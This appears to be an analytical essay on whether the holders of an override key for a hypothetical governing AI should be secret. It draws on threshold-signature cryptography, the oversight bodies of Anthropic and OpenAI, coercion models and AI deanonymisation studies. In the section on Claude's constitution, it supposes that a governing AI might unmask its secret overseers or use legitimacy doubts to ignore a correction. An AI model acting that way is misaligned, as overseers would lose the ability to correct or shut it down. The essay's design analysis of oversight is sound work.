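*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) describes a scheme that hides the signers from the public but has a separate tracing key that can identify them. Earlier threshold signatures either identified the signers to everybody or hid them from everybody. Boneh and Komlo give the example of a bank where three of five executives must approve a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank needs to know which three approved it.

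In their simplest design, a "combiner" collects the signers' contributions into a signature that identifies them, then encrypts it. The combiner also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the encrypted data contains enough valid signatures without learning whose they are. Whoever holds the tracing key can decrypt it and identify the signers.

The combiner could instead keep a private record of who signed each order. Boneh and Komlo reject this because corrupt signers could get the combiner to leave them out, or delete the entry later. Their design puts the evidence in the signature itself, so every valid signature can be traced to its signers.

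On an override council, the information would be divided like this:

| | Can check that the order is valid | Knows who signed |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Yes | No |
| A member who did not sign | Yes | No, even if all nine pool their signing keys |
| A member who signed | Yes | Their own part, and in some versions the others' |
| The combiner | Yes | Yes |
| The tracer | Yes | Yes, after using the tracing key |

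The combiner's and tracer's keys do not let anyone use the override or frame an innocent member. Boneh and Komlo prove that even a corrupt quorum with both keys cannot produce a valid signature that traces to someone who did not sign that order.

The scheme hides how the members voted, but not who they are. The tracing key might show that members 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 signed, but identifying member 7 would still require a roster. If a court held the key and a separate body kept the roster, they would have to cooperate to name a signer. A thief with only the key would learn five numbers, while one with only the roster would learn all nine names but not which five had signed.

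### Who should hold the tracing key?

Boneh and Komlo let whoever uses the scheme decide what to do with the tracing key. Publishing it would let everyone see who signed, and destroying it would hide the signers permanently. Otherwise, a trusted party could hold it, several parties could share it, or someone could keep it in a "safety deposit box" until there was a reason to trace a signature.

A coerced tracer could not shut down the AI or stop the council from doing so. But the tracer could hand over the key, and an attacker with copies of the council's past orders could then identify everyone who signed them, including members who had since retired. A coerced tracer could also refuse to identify corrupt signers. Even without coercion, members who suspected that a minister could secretly use the key might vote as if the minister were watching.

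Splitting the tracing key makes it harder to abuse. Suppose a court, an auditor, an ombudsman and two opposing parties in parliament each hold a share, and any three together can identify a signer. An attacker would have to win over three of them to expose the signers, and corrupt signers would need three to refuse in order to stay hidden. Raising the quorum to four would make exposure harder, but two refusals would then be enough to protect corrupt signers.

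Later designs try to control the tracer. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) criticises the original scheme for relying on a central, honest combiner and tracer, and spreads both jobs over several parties. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* adds hidden witnesses to the tracing, so that a tracer cannot identify signers unobserved. The witnesses could alert a parliament to improper tracing, but the council would then have another set of secret people to choose and protect.

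Boneh and Komlo also suggest a weaker kind of tracing, in which the tracer can only confirm whether a suspected group signed. That would give a small council almost no extra protection. There are only 126 ways to choose five people from nine, so a tracer could test every group.

The encryption that hides the signers' names also has to hold for as long as the signers need protection. If a governing AI ever broke it, the AI could read every encrypted name it had copied. Unconditionally anonymous ring signatures avoid this danger because they contain no encrypted names.

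### Nine keys or nine people?

All these schemes count keys. The scheme by Aranha and colleagues can check that five signatures come from five different keys, because it can detect when the same key has signed the same message twice. *LTRAS* (2026) includes a similar check in a scheme for moving assets between blockchains. Neither scheme can detect whether one person holds two keys. A similar gap in Colombia meant that a single informant could pass as several witnesses.

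Algorand weights users by how much money they hold, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting an account among a hundred invented people. The system is safe as long as honest users own more than two thirds of the money. If an override council weighted its members this way, people could buy control of the override.

A council would instead need an office to check that each member was a real person who had not already enrolled, perhaps using identity documents and fingerprints. The office could then certify the member's key with a blind signature, which is like signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The office would know that it had certified one key per person, but not which key belonged to whom.

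This would prevent the office from linking votes to names. It would also make a corrupt member harder to remove, because nobody could tell which key to cancel without that member's help. The government might have to cancel all nine keys and start again.

Blind signatures don't stop a dishonest office from certifying five keys for itself. Requiring two rival offices to check every member would help, but more people would then know who the members were.

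### Holders who do nothing

Tracing can identify people who sign an order, but if five members refuse to shut down a dangerous AI, they may leave no signature to trace.

Networks of computers have a similar problem, because enough silent machines can stop the rest from reaching a decision. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) studies when it is possible to prove which machines were responsible. In its scheme, machines that see no progress blame others for failing to do their part. When messages arrive on time, honest machines never blame each other, so if most machines are honest, a majority can never blame an honest one. By comparing many failed rounds, the scheme can identify at least some of the guilty machines. It works only if fewer than half of the machines are corrupt and communication is unreliable less than half of the time.

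The first condition would be a problem for a council of nine with a quorum of five, because blocking the override takes five members, who are a majority and could blame the four honest ones. With a quorum of seven, three members could block the override, but the six honest members could outvote them when assigning blame. A higher quorum would therefore make the override easier to block, but it would also make the members who block it easier to punish.

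Blame is harder to assign when a member answers some colleagues and ignores others. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vigil*, write that "silence leaves no signatures". If member 3 says that member 7 never sent a vote, outsiders can't tell whether member 7 failed to send it or member 3 is pretending not to have received it. Acting on only a few complaints can therefore lead to many false accusations. In a test where 2% of messages went missing, requiring only one more accuser than the number of corrupt machines the system could tolerate led to false accusations against 91.2% of honest machines. Requiring a majority reduced this to 0.002%.

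A trusted public noticeboard would settle such disputes, because everyone could see whether member 7's numbered vote had appeared by the deadline. The council would also need a rule about when votes were due. *SoK* (2026), a survey of related computer systems, explains that honest machines can identify missing votes only if they can work out which votes each of the other machines was supposed to send.

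None of this helps with a member who votes on time to keep a dangerous AI running. The member might be corrupt, frightened or mistaken, and the vote would look the same in each case. A signature made at gunpoint is still mathematically valid, and tracing it would identify the victim rather than the gunman. Choosing people with good judgement and finding out why they voted as they did would still take interviews, investigations and some kind of court.

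A council can, however, choose which mistakes leave evidence of who made them. Engineers could design the governing AI's chips to stop after a week without a new licence signed by five of the nine members. Members who kept a harmful AI running would then have to sign its licence, and the tracer could identify them. But five members could shut down a useful AI by not signing, and they would leave no signatures to identify them.

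## The named overseers of today's AI companies

No major AI company is known to use cryptography to hide its overseers' identities. The people most like override holders today are a few overseers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies publish these overseers' names. The overseers can replace directors or halt the release of a new model, but none is known to hold a key that turns off a model already in use. They also oversee companies rather than a governing AI, so their cases are better evidence about pressure on publicly known people than about how an override would work.

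### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because the directors of such a corporation are still directly accountable only to shareholders. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

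Anthropic's Trust had four trustees in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs. The founders helped choose the first trustees. According to Anthropic, existing trustees have since chosen new ones in consultation with the company, and each serves a one-year term.

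The Trust's power comes from a single special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, this share lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven). Another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

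If the trustees decided that Claude was dangerous and that Anthropic should switch it off, they could not order this themselves. The prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to persuade the four directors they had chosen, or replace them. Those four would have to outvote the other three and instruct the chief executive, who would instruct the engineers. This would be slow, and an attacker could try to bribe or frighten people at every stage.

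#### Empty seats

Vacancies can weaken the Trust without anyone changing its rules. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and it had not chosen a replacement by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who had studied the company's certificate of incorporation. That left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie, so the Trust had lost its majority. The Trust was also two trustees short until Stubbs joined later in October.

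Outsiders could see these gaps because the names were public, and loops urged the Trust to fill the board seat. If a secret override council of nine shrank to six, the public would find out only if someone published the number. If the quorum were five, an attacker could block the override by winning over two of the six members, whereas blocking the full council would take five.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, gave up his seat as a trustee in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a company can legally offer jobs to the people who oversee it, and outsiders can watch for this only if they know who those people are. If the override holders for a governing AI were secret, outsiders couldn't tell when one of them went to work for the company that built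 it.

#### Public names, private rules

Anthropic published the names of the Trust's members before it published the Trust's rules. Before the prospectus appeared, loops noted that the trust agreement was not public, nor was a voting agreement that might restrict whom the Trust could appoint. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, also called the Trust opaque and said its terms were undisclosed.

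The prospectus followed four days later, and from it Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) had described a similar safeguard for investors, under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time. Someone who wanted to disable the Trust might therefore try to influence the people who could overrule the trustees rather than the trustees themselves.

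Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* that even with Anthropic's prospectus, it is unclear who would make the final decision about releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

A secret override council could instead publish its rules and withhold its members' names. The rules may be more useful for judging whether the override would work. Outsiders learn a good deal about one person's experience from knowing that Bernanke is a trustee, but they don't learn who can overrule the trustees.

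Some of the newly published rules are worth copying. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, in three groups, once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. Companies once favoured staggered terms as a defence against hostile takeovers. They would also make it harder for a new government to fill an override council with loyal members all at once, provided the government could not dismiss members early.

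#### Named but hard to remove

Publishing trustees' names does not by itself make them accountable. The Trust gives some account of itself in a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. Journalists can question the trustees and critics can embarrass them, but the public cannot vote them out, and fellow trustees choose their successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that picking five people for this role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

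Fortune (2026) draws a comparison with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board inside the much larger Unilever. A critic of that arrangement told the magazine that the board could do as it liked, however much it damaged Unilever, and that its members were hard to remove. Several American states together sold almost $1 billion of pension fund investments. An override council whose members were publicly known could have the same fault if the law gave nobody the power to dismiss them.

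### Altman's dismissal and return

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Fortune reports, and investors also pressured the board. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was returning as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

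The directors may not have been trying to stop a dangerous AI when they dismissed Altman. Fortune says safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason, but Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, so the episode is better evidence of what happens when overseers defy almost everyone their organisation depends on.

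Hiding the directors' names would hardly have helped. The employees were threatening to quit en masse, which they could do without knowing how any director had voted. Emperor Franz Joseph had similar leverage over the cardinals in 1903, because he could see whom they elected pope. An anonymous board might have done even worse, since it would have struggled to convince angry employees that it had good reasons.

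#### Lawful pressure and coercion

The pressure on the board was intense but, as far as is known, lawful. One way to distinguish lawful pressure from coercion is to ask whether people have the right to do what they threaten. Employees have the right to resign if the board doesn't bring him back, but someone who threatens to hurt a board member's daughter over it is committing a crime.

Lawful pressure is part of how accountability works. Officials explain themselves partly because people might otherwise protest, resign or vote against them. The risk of coercion is a reason to hide the name of someone who holds the power to correct a governing AI, but a holder who also escaped all criticism would be unaccountable.

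The test has gaps, because a legal job offer can influence an overseer as much as a bribe would, and lawful pressure can defeat an override. Suppose five of nine council members shut down a governing AI, and the engineers who keep the country's hospitals and power stations running threaten to resign unless the council turns it back on. The engineers are within their rights, but if nobody can replace them, the council may have to give way. Keeping the council members' names secret would not prevent this, so the government would need enough trained people and backup systems to manage without the AI.

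### OpenAI's power to halt a release

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee a power that looks more like an override. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

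The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend all the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter is the only person besides Bonta named in the agreement. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI standards for the US government, joined the committee in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

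Because Kolter is publicly named as chair, outsiders can check that he stays off the company's board. Most of his fellow directors may be less independent. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that many of them also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She added that it is hard to know how well a company is governed, because the law requires it to publish little. Even if outsiders know every overseer's name, they may be unable to tell how closely any of them has examined a new model.

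The committee also acts earlier than an override would. An internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks, Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release, and the committee can halt the release. Customers then keep using the old model. A governing AI would already be running when somebody noticed a problem, and shutting it down could interrupt pensions, courts and ambulances. The people who decided to do that would face far more pressure than a committee that delays a product.

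### The attacks on Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI said a man had been arrested (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*, 2026). *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the accused, aged 20, opposed AI and had written about its danger to humanity. Authorities said he had travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman, and he faces a charge of attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

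A second attack on Sam Altman's home, this time with gunfire, came within three days of the first. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* that authorities blamed the first attack on hatred of AI. The motive for the gunfire is less clear, so the second attack is weaker evidence of danger to people who control AI.

Trying to kill someone differs somewhat from targeted coercion, because a victim who dies can't comply with a demand. But it can frighten whoever takes over the job. In Colombia, drug traffickers killed judges partly to intimidate other judges.

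Altman is also an imperfect comparison for an override holder, because he is probably the best-known person in the industry and no company could keep its chief executive's name secret. His company might have kept his address secret, though, and the attackers needed that more than his name.

There seem to be no publicly known attacks on Anthropic's trustees or members of OpenAI's safety committee. That may be because few people know what they do, or because attacking them would achieve little. Neither reason would protect publicly named members of an override council. They would probably be famous within a day of shutting down a governing AI, and each member's consent could decide whether it stayed off.

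The violence does not seem to have made the companies hide their overseers. Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026 and Stubbs's in October, with details of their careers, and OpenAI's foundation announced Christiano's in between. The companies evidently thought the benefits of publicity outweighed the risk. But some of those benefits go to the companies, since a respected name can reassure investors and regulators, while the trustees and committee members bear most of the risk. A government would be similarly tempted to name its override holders for its own benefit, even though they would bear most of the risk.

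### Would an AI accept correction from people it cannot identify?

A governing AI might itself care who was correcting it. The nearest thing to evidence of this is the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. It describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, and Anthropic uses it in training.

Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain or keep extreme power illegitimately. Claude's constitution gives three main questions for judging legitimacy, which cover process, accountability and transparency. The first is whether people gain and use the power by methods widely accepted as fair, or by fraud, coercion or getting around the law. The second is whether others can check the power and later contest or undo what was done with it. The third is whether people act openly or rely on concealment and misdirection.

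Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not undermine appropriate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. When the parties Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic's reasons are that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and that an AI that chose its own overseers would be dangerous. It does not claim this authority on the basis of special wisdom.

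Claude should also doubt unverified messages sent in Anthropic's name. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, escape or resist being shut down.

Claude is supposed to accept correction from an official process, whether or not it knows the names of the employees who carried it out.

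#### Applying the tests to a secret council

What follows is inference, because the constitution does not discuss a secret override council and describes what one company wants from its AI, not how a governing AI would behave.

Suppose a law creates a nine-member council and publishes its powers, its quorum of five and how it selects members. Only the names are secret, and an independent court keeps the list of members.

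The council would probably pass the test of process if someone independent checked that each selection followed the law. Publishing the rules would not be enough. Peru's anonymous judges worked under a published decree, but the president who issued it had just closed Congress.

The council would pass the test of accountability only if the court could question and remove members and reverse a corrupt shutdown.

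The council would conceal something important, its members' names, but it would do so openly, as voters do when they use a secret ballot. But hidden names could also cover a real deception, such as an official having invented five of the nine members. The council therefore seems to pass on transparency, but only narrowly, and only while someone trustworthy can check who its members are. A council whose existence was secret would almost certainly fail.

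Public names matter more for some orders than for others. An AI that followed the same principles as Claude would not resist a shutdown even if it had doubts about the council, so the override would still work if the names were secret. If five members told the AI to ignore one region's votes in an election, it should refuse whether or not it knew their names. An order to inspect one company less often would be harder to judge, because it might be an honest correction or the result of a bribe. Public names would help outsiders tell which it was.

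Letting the AI apply these tests itself would be risky. Checking for conflicts of interest would give it a reason to work out who the nine members were, and it might well succeed. It could also use doubts about the council's legitimacy as an excuse to ignore a correction it disliked. A safer design would leave questions of legitimacy to the court and have the AI check only that an order carried valid signatures from five members. Orders signed with stolen keys would also pass that check, so the law might let secret holders pause or shut down the AI but not give it new goals.

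## Comparing the two failures with numbers

Whether an override council's members should be secret depends on how likely coercion and bad appointments are, and nobody has measured either. An economic model of bribes and threats helps explain why officials give in, and some arithmetic shows how easily the answer can change.

### Why attackers mix bribes with threats

Monreal promised Mexico judges who would face neither silver nor lead, while *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models an official who faces both. A group that wants a favour offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p*, such as violence, a lawsuit or a smear campaign. The guilt and risk of getting caught that come with accepting count as a loss of *c*. With a salary of *w*, the official gets *w* + *b* − *c* by accepting and *w* − *p* by refusing, and so gives in if *b* is at least *c* − *p*.

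A small bribe can be a sign of a large threat. For example, suppose the salary is worth 100 and *c* is 40. Without a threat, the group has to pay 40. If it threatens harm worth 25, a bribe of 15 is enough, because the official ends up with 75 whether they accept (100 + 15 − 40) or refuse (100 − 25).

Threats also cost the group something. Some officials can't accept the offer, perhaps because they are incorruptible or somebody is watching them, and the group then has to pay to punish them. In the model, the first small bribe and the first small threat cost almost nothing, but each increase costs more than the last, so the cheapest offer always contains some of both.

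The model has only one official, who gets a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. *A Capture Theory of Committees* extends the comparison to groups. Its committee members treat a bribe and an equally large threat as interchangeable, but the outsider prefers the threat because he doesn't have to carry it out if the committee gives way. The paper suggests enlarging the committee or spending more money to shield its members.

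### Who would still take the job?

In the model, people choose between public office and private work before any offer arrives. More able people earn more in private work, and the government hires the most able applicant. With a salary of 100 and no threats, it can hire someone who would earn 100 elsewhere. If candidates expect a threat worth 25, anyone who could earn more than 75 elsewhere stays away. Bribes alone don't have this effect, because the group pays just enough to cover what the official loses by accepting.

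Evidence from Italy supports this. *Strike One To Educate One Hundred* (Daniele, 2019) found that after criminal organisations murdered local politicians, voters elected politicians with considerably less human capital (roughly, education and skills), even in nearby towns. *Organised crime, institutions and political quality* (Daniele and Geys, 2015) studied more than 1,500 southern Italian municipalities and found that politicians' average education rose after the state acted against mafia infiltration.

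Higher pay might attract better candidates, but it can also bring more violence. Pulejo and Querubín, in *Plata y Plomo*, found that raising the pay of Italian municipal cabinets led to more criminal attacks on their members. They think this is because better-paid officials were less willing to do what criminals wanted.

Secrecy might attract able people to an override council by making threats less likely, but it would also appeal to anyone who hoped to sell a vote unnoticed. Dal Bó and colleagues found a similar conflict when they added legal immunity to their model. Immunity protects honest officials from false accusations, but it also protects corrupt officials from true ones. In the model, it reduces corruption where courts are bad at telling true accusations from false ones and increases it where they are good at it. By analogy, a country with capable police and courts has less to gain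 and more to lose from hiding its override holders.

### Capturing five of nine

Suppose a council of nine has a quorum of five, and one attacker makes one serious attempt to capture it. Every probability in this example is an assumption:

- A holder whom the attacker can find yields with probability 0.5.
- If the names are secret, the attacker finds each holder with probability 0.3.
- The whole roster leaks with probability 0.1.
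- Each holder is corrupt from the start with probability 0.3 if the names are secret, or 0.1 if public scrutiny keeps out some bad candidates.

There is a little evidence for the first number. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, told 463 mayors to resign and threatened to kidnap or kill them. Two months later, according to Dal Bó and colleagues, 222 (48%) had resigned and two mayors were dead. But resigning is easier than casting a dishonest vote, and a government could protect nine people much better than hundreds of mayors.

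If each holder yields with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that exactly *j* of the nine yield is C(9, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *j*), where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from nine. The chance of capture is the sum of these results for *j* = 5 to 9. For named holders, *p* = 0.5, so the chance of capture is exactly 50%.

The attacker has to find a secret holder before coercing them, so *p* falls to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the chance of capture falls to 0.56%. A leak has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the chance of capture to 50%, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.56% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.5%. About nine tenths of this risk comes from the leak, so guarding the roster would help more than hiding each person a little better.

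Using the same formula, the chance of a corrupt majority is 9.9% when each holder is corrupt with probability 0.3, and 0.09% when that probability is 0.1. The table combines the two risks, first under the original assumptions and then with better protection. The second case assumes that measures such as guards and safe housing cut the chance of yielding to 0.2 for both named and secret holders.

| | Named, yield 0.5 | Secret, yield 0.5 | Named, yield 0.2 | Secret, yield 0.2 |
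|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced majority | 50% | 5.5% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Corrupt majority | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Either | 50% | 15% | 2.0% | 10% |

Secrecy is clearly better when holders are easy to frighten, and publicity when they are well protected. The two are equally good when the probability that a holder yields is about 0.31.

The result depends just as much on the quality of appointments. If a confidential background check cut the chance that a secret holder is corrupt from 0.3 to 0.2, the well-protected secret council would fail 2.2% of the time, close to the named council's 2.0%. Threats might also drive good candidates away from the named council. If that doubled its members' chance of being corrupt to 0.2, its total chance of failure would rise to 3.9%, still well below 10%.

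#### Mixed majorities

The table leaves out majorities that are partly coerced and partly corrupt. If three coerced holders and two bribed ones serve the same attacker, the attacker controls the council even though neither group is a majority on its own.

Suppose every corrupt holder works for the attacker. A named holder is then lost with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the named council falls 62% of the time, compared with 33% for the secret council. With better protection, the named council falls 7.6% of the time and the secret one 18%. All four risks are higher than before, but the same council is safer in each case, and the break-even chance of yielding is still about 0.32.

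### When one failure leads to others

These calculations treat each holder's fate as independent of the others', but the fates of nine colleagues facing the same enemy are probably linked.

Suppose the secret holders meet in person, and an attacker who finds one can follow that person to the other eight. The chance of finding at least one of the nine, and therefore all of them, is 1 − 0.7^9, or 96%. This raises the chance of capture from 0.56% to 48%, even without a leak, so secrecy would have achieved almost nothing.

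Bad appointments can also be correlated. In Peru, the government that appointed the anonymous judges could also pressure them. If one official chose all nine holders, they might all be honest or all be corrupt. An average corruption rate of 0.3 would then mean a 30% chance of a corrupt majority instead of 9.9%. For the named council, the chance would be 10% instead of 0.09%, because scrutiny of individuals would no longer be combined with the protection of having nine independent members.

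Holders may also yield because they expect others to. Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* describes a bribe that pays far more for a decisive vote and can win over a whole committee for almost nothing. A gunman could have a similar effect by convincing each holder that four others have already given in.

Adding members helps only if most of them would resist. If each named holder yields with probability 0.2, raising the required majority from five of nine to ten of nineteen cuts the chance of capture from 2.0% to 0.16%. If each yields with probability 0.5, the chance stays at 50%. If most would yield, a larger council is easier to capture.

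### How long would the names stay hidden?

The assumed 0.3 chance of finding each secret holder is especially uncertain, because AI has made anonymous people much easier to identify. Success rates in recent experiments ranged from about 3% to 67%, depending on how much the anonymous people had revealed.

The low figures come from 1,250 real interviews about work, which Anthropic published without the participants' names. Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) kept 53 of the same interviews as identifiable. Scientists who talked about their research were easier to find. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews to published work, and Lermen and colleagues named 9 of 33 scientists. Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues could be certain of every match, because nobody outside Anthropic had the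 true names. The 67% comes from the Hacker News users, who had once linked to their LinkedIn pages.

A large pool of candidates hides a person less well than one might expect. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, they found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, while keeping 90% of their guesses correct.

The technology is also improving quickly. In 2023, *Anonymity at Risk?*, by Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, found that language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, and judged the risk minimal in the vast majority of cases. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the people in a sample of Wen and Li's synthetic interviews that at least one model had already solved. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95%. The older model was a small one, so the gap probably overstates a year's progress.

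#### Unsigned reasons can reveal their author

If a secret council published unsigned reasons for its decisions, readers might be able to work out who wrote them. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors. It ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty researchers doing the same task scored 11%, below the 20% expected from guessing, so comparing the model with them exaggerates its ability. The model did much better when the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, which suggests that it relied heavily on each person's usual subjects.

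In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished passage of 125 words, which the model identified as most likely Piper's. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that another journalist got the same result with part of a 2019 book, although the book may have been in the model's training data. Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, but it sometimes guessed other people in the same circle.

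A retired judge with hundreds of signed rulings would therefore be a poor choice to write a secret council's reasons. A clerk could rewrite the reasons, but the subject and the argument might still be recognisable. In Wen and Li's sample, masking names and then paraphrasing the text lowered average accuracy only from 75% to 46%. Cutting a governing AI off from the web wouldn't be enough either, since three models correctly named 15% to 28% of the full set of interviewees without search.

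Wrong guesses are also dangerous, because someone who never held the override could receive the threats meant for a holder. When an agent had the right name in its search results but settled on a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

#### Names wear out

If the chance of finding each holder rises from 0.3 to 0.67, the rate for the Hacker News users, and found holders still yield half the time, the secret council's total risk rises from 15% to 26%. If the chance rises to 0.9, the total risk is 45%. At about 0.95, the secret council becomes riskier than the named one, because it has lost most of its protection from coercion and still has more corrupt members.

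If 0.3 were instead the chance of finding each holder in any one year, an attacker would know about half the names after two years and 97% after ten. Secrecy would stop being worthwhile in the ninth year. Two-year terms would keep the risk near 19%, but each new group would bring more chances to appoint someone corrupt.

One leak could do the same damage much faster. Politico reported that ICE List, a campaign that includes an AI project to unmask US immigration officers, had published the names of more than 100 employees. ICE List's founder later said a government employee had supplied information on about 4,500 employees, according to Police1's *‘ICE List’ doxxing site alleges DHS whistleblower leaked identities of 4,500 agents*.

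### Blocking an order is often easier than issuing one

On a council of nine, issuing an order is as hard as blocking one only when the quorum is five. The next table again uses the assumption that a holder yields half the time once found, and it excludes corrupt appointments.

| Holders the attacker needs | Named council | Secret council, with a 10% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 91% | 22% |
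| Five | 50% | 5.5% |
| Seven | 9% | 0.9% |

With a quorum of seven, an attacker has a 9% chance of forcing a named council to issue an order but a 91% chance of blocking one. With a quorum of three, the chance of forcing an order rises to 91% and the chance of blocking one falls to 9%.

Even when blocking an order takes as many holders as issuing one, blocking is probably easier. A frightened holder can help block an order by staying at home or resigning, as the Colombian mayors did, but has to turn up and use a key to help issue one.

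Honest disagreement also helps an attacker who wants to keep the governing AI running. If two of the nine sincerely believe the AI is working well, the attacker needs only three of the other seven, and the chance of success rises from 50% to 77%.

### Stopping the AI or redirecting it

An attacker who captured the council could do far more with the power to give a governing AI new goals than with the power to stop it. Stopping the AI without good reason might delay pensions and permits, but giving it new goals could put the attacker in control of the government. In the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, a group applies pressure only if the favour it wants is worth more than the pressure costs, so a more valuable power attracts more attackers.

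Stopping the AI and redirecting it could require different quorums. If any three of the nine holders could stop it but redirecting it took seven, an attacker would need to capture seven to prevent a stop or force a redirection. With named holders who each yield half the time, either attack would succeed 9% of the time. But the attacker would have a 91% chance of capturing the three holders needed to force a needless stop or block an honest redirection.

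Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on which mistakes a country can undo. This comparison assumes attackers are equally likely to want to cause a needless stop or prevent a necessary one. If named holders yield half the time, a quorum of three for stopping the AI is better than a quorum of five whenever preventing a necessary stop does more harm than causing a needless one. If they yield only a fifth of the time, preventing a necessary stop has to be about 13 times as harmful for the lower quorum to be better, because needless stops become the main danger.

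A needless stop is usually easier to reverse, since engineers can switch the AI back on. But if hospitals and power stations can't run without it, people may die in the meantime. Backup systems would therefore make a low quorum for stopping the AI much safer.

Repeated attempts also matter more when harm is irreversible. The earlier totals cover a single attempt, for which the named council with good protection had the lower risk, at 2% against 10%. Scrutiny reduces the risk of corrupt members once, when the government appoints them, but coercion can happen repeatedly. If attempts were independent and one success caused permanent harm, the secret council would have the lower total risk from the sixth attempt onwards. After ten attempts, the risk would be 18% for the named council and 12% for the secret one.

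That comparison makes secrecy look safer than it is, because the attacker would probably learn more names with each attempt. It may also exaggerate the danger to the named council, since a holder who has refused one threat may well refuse the next.
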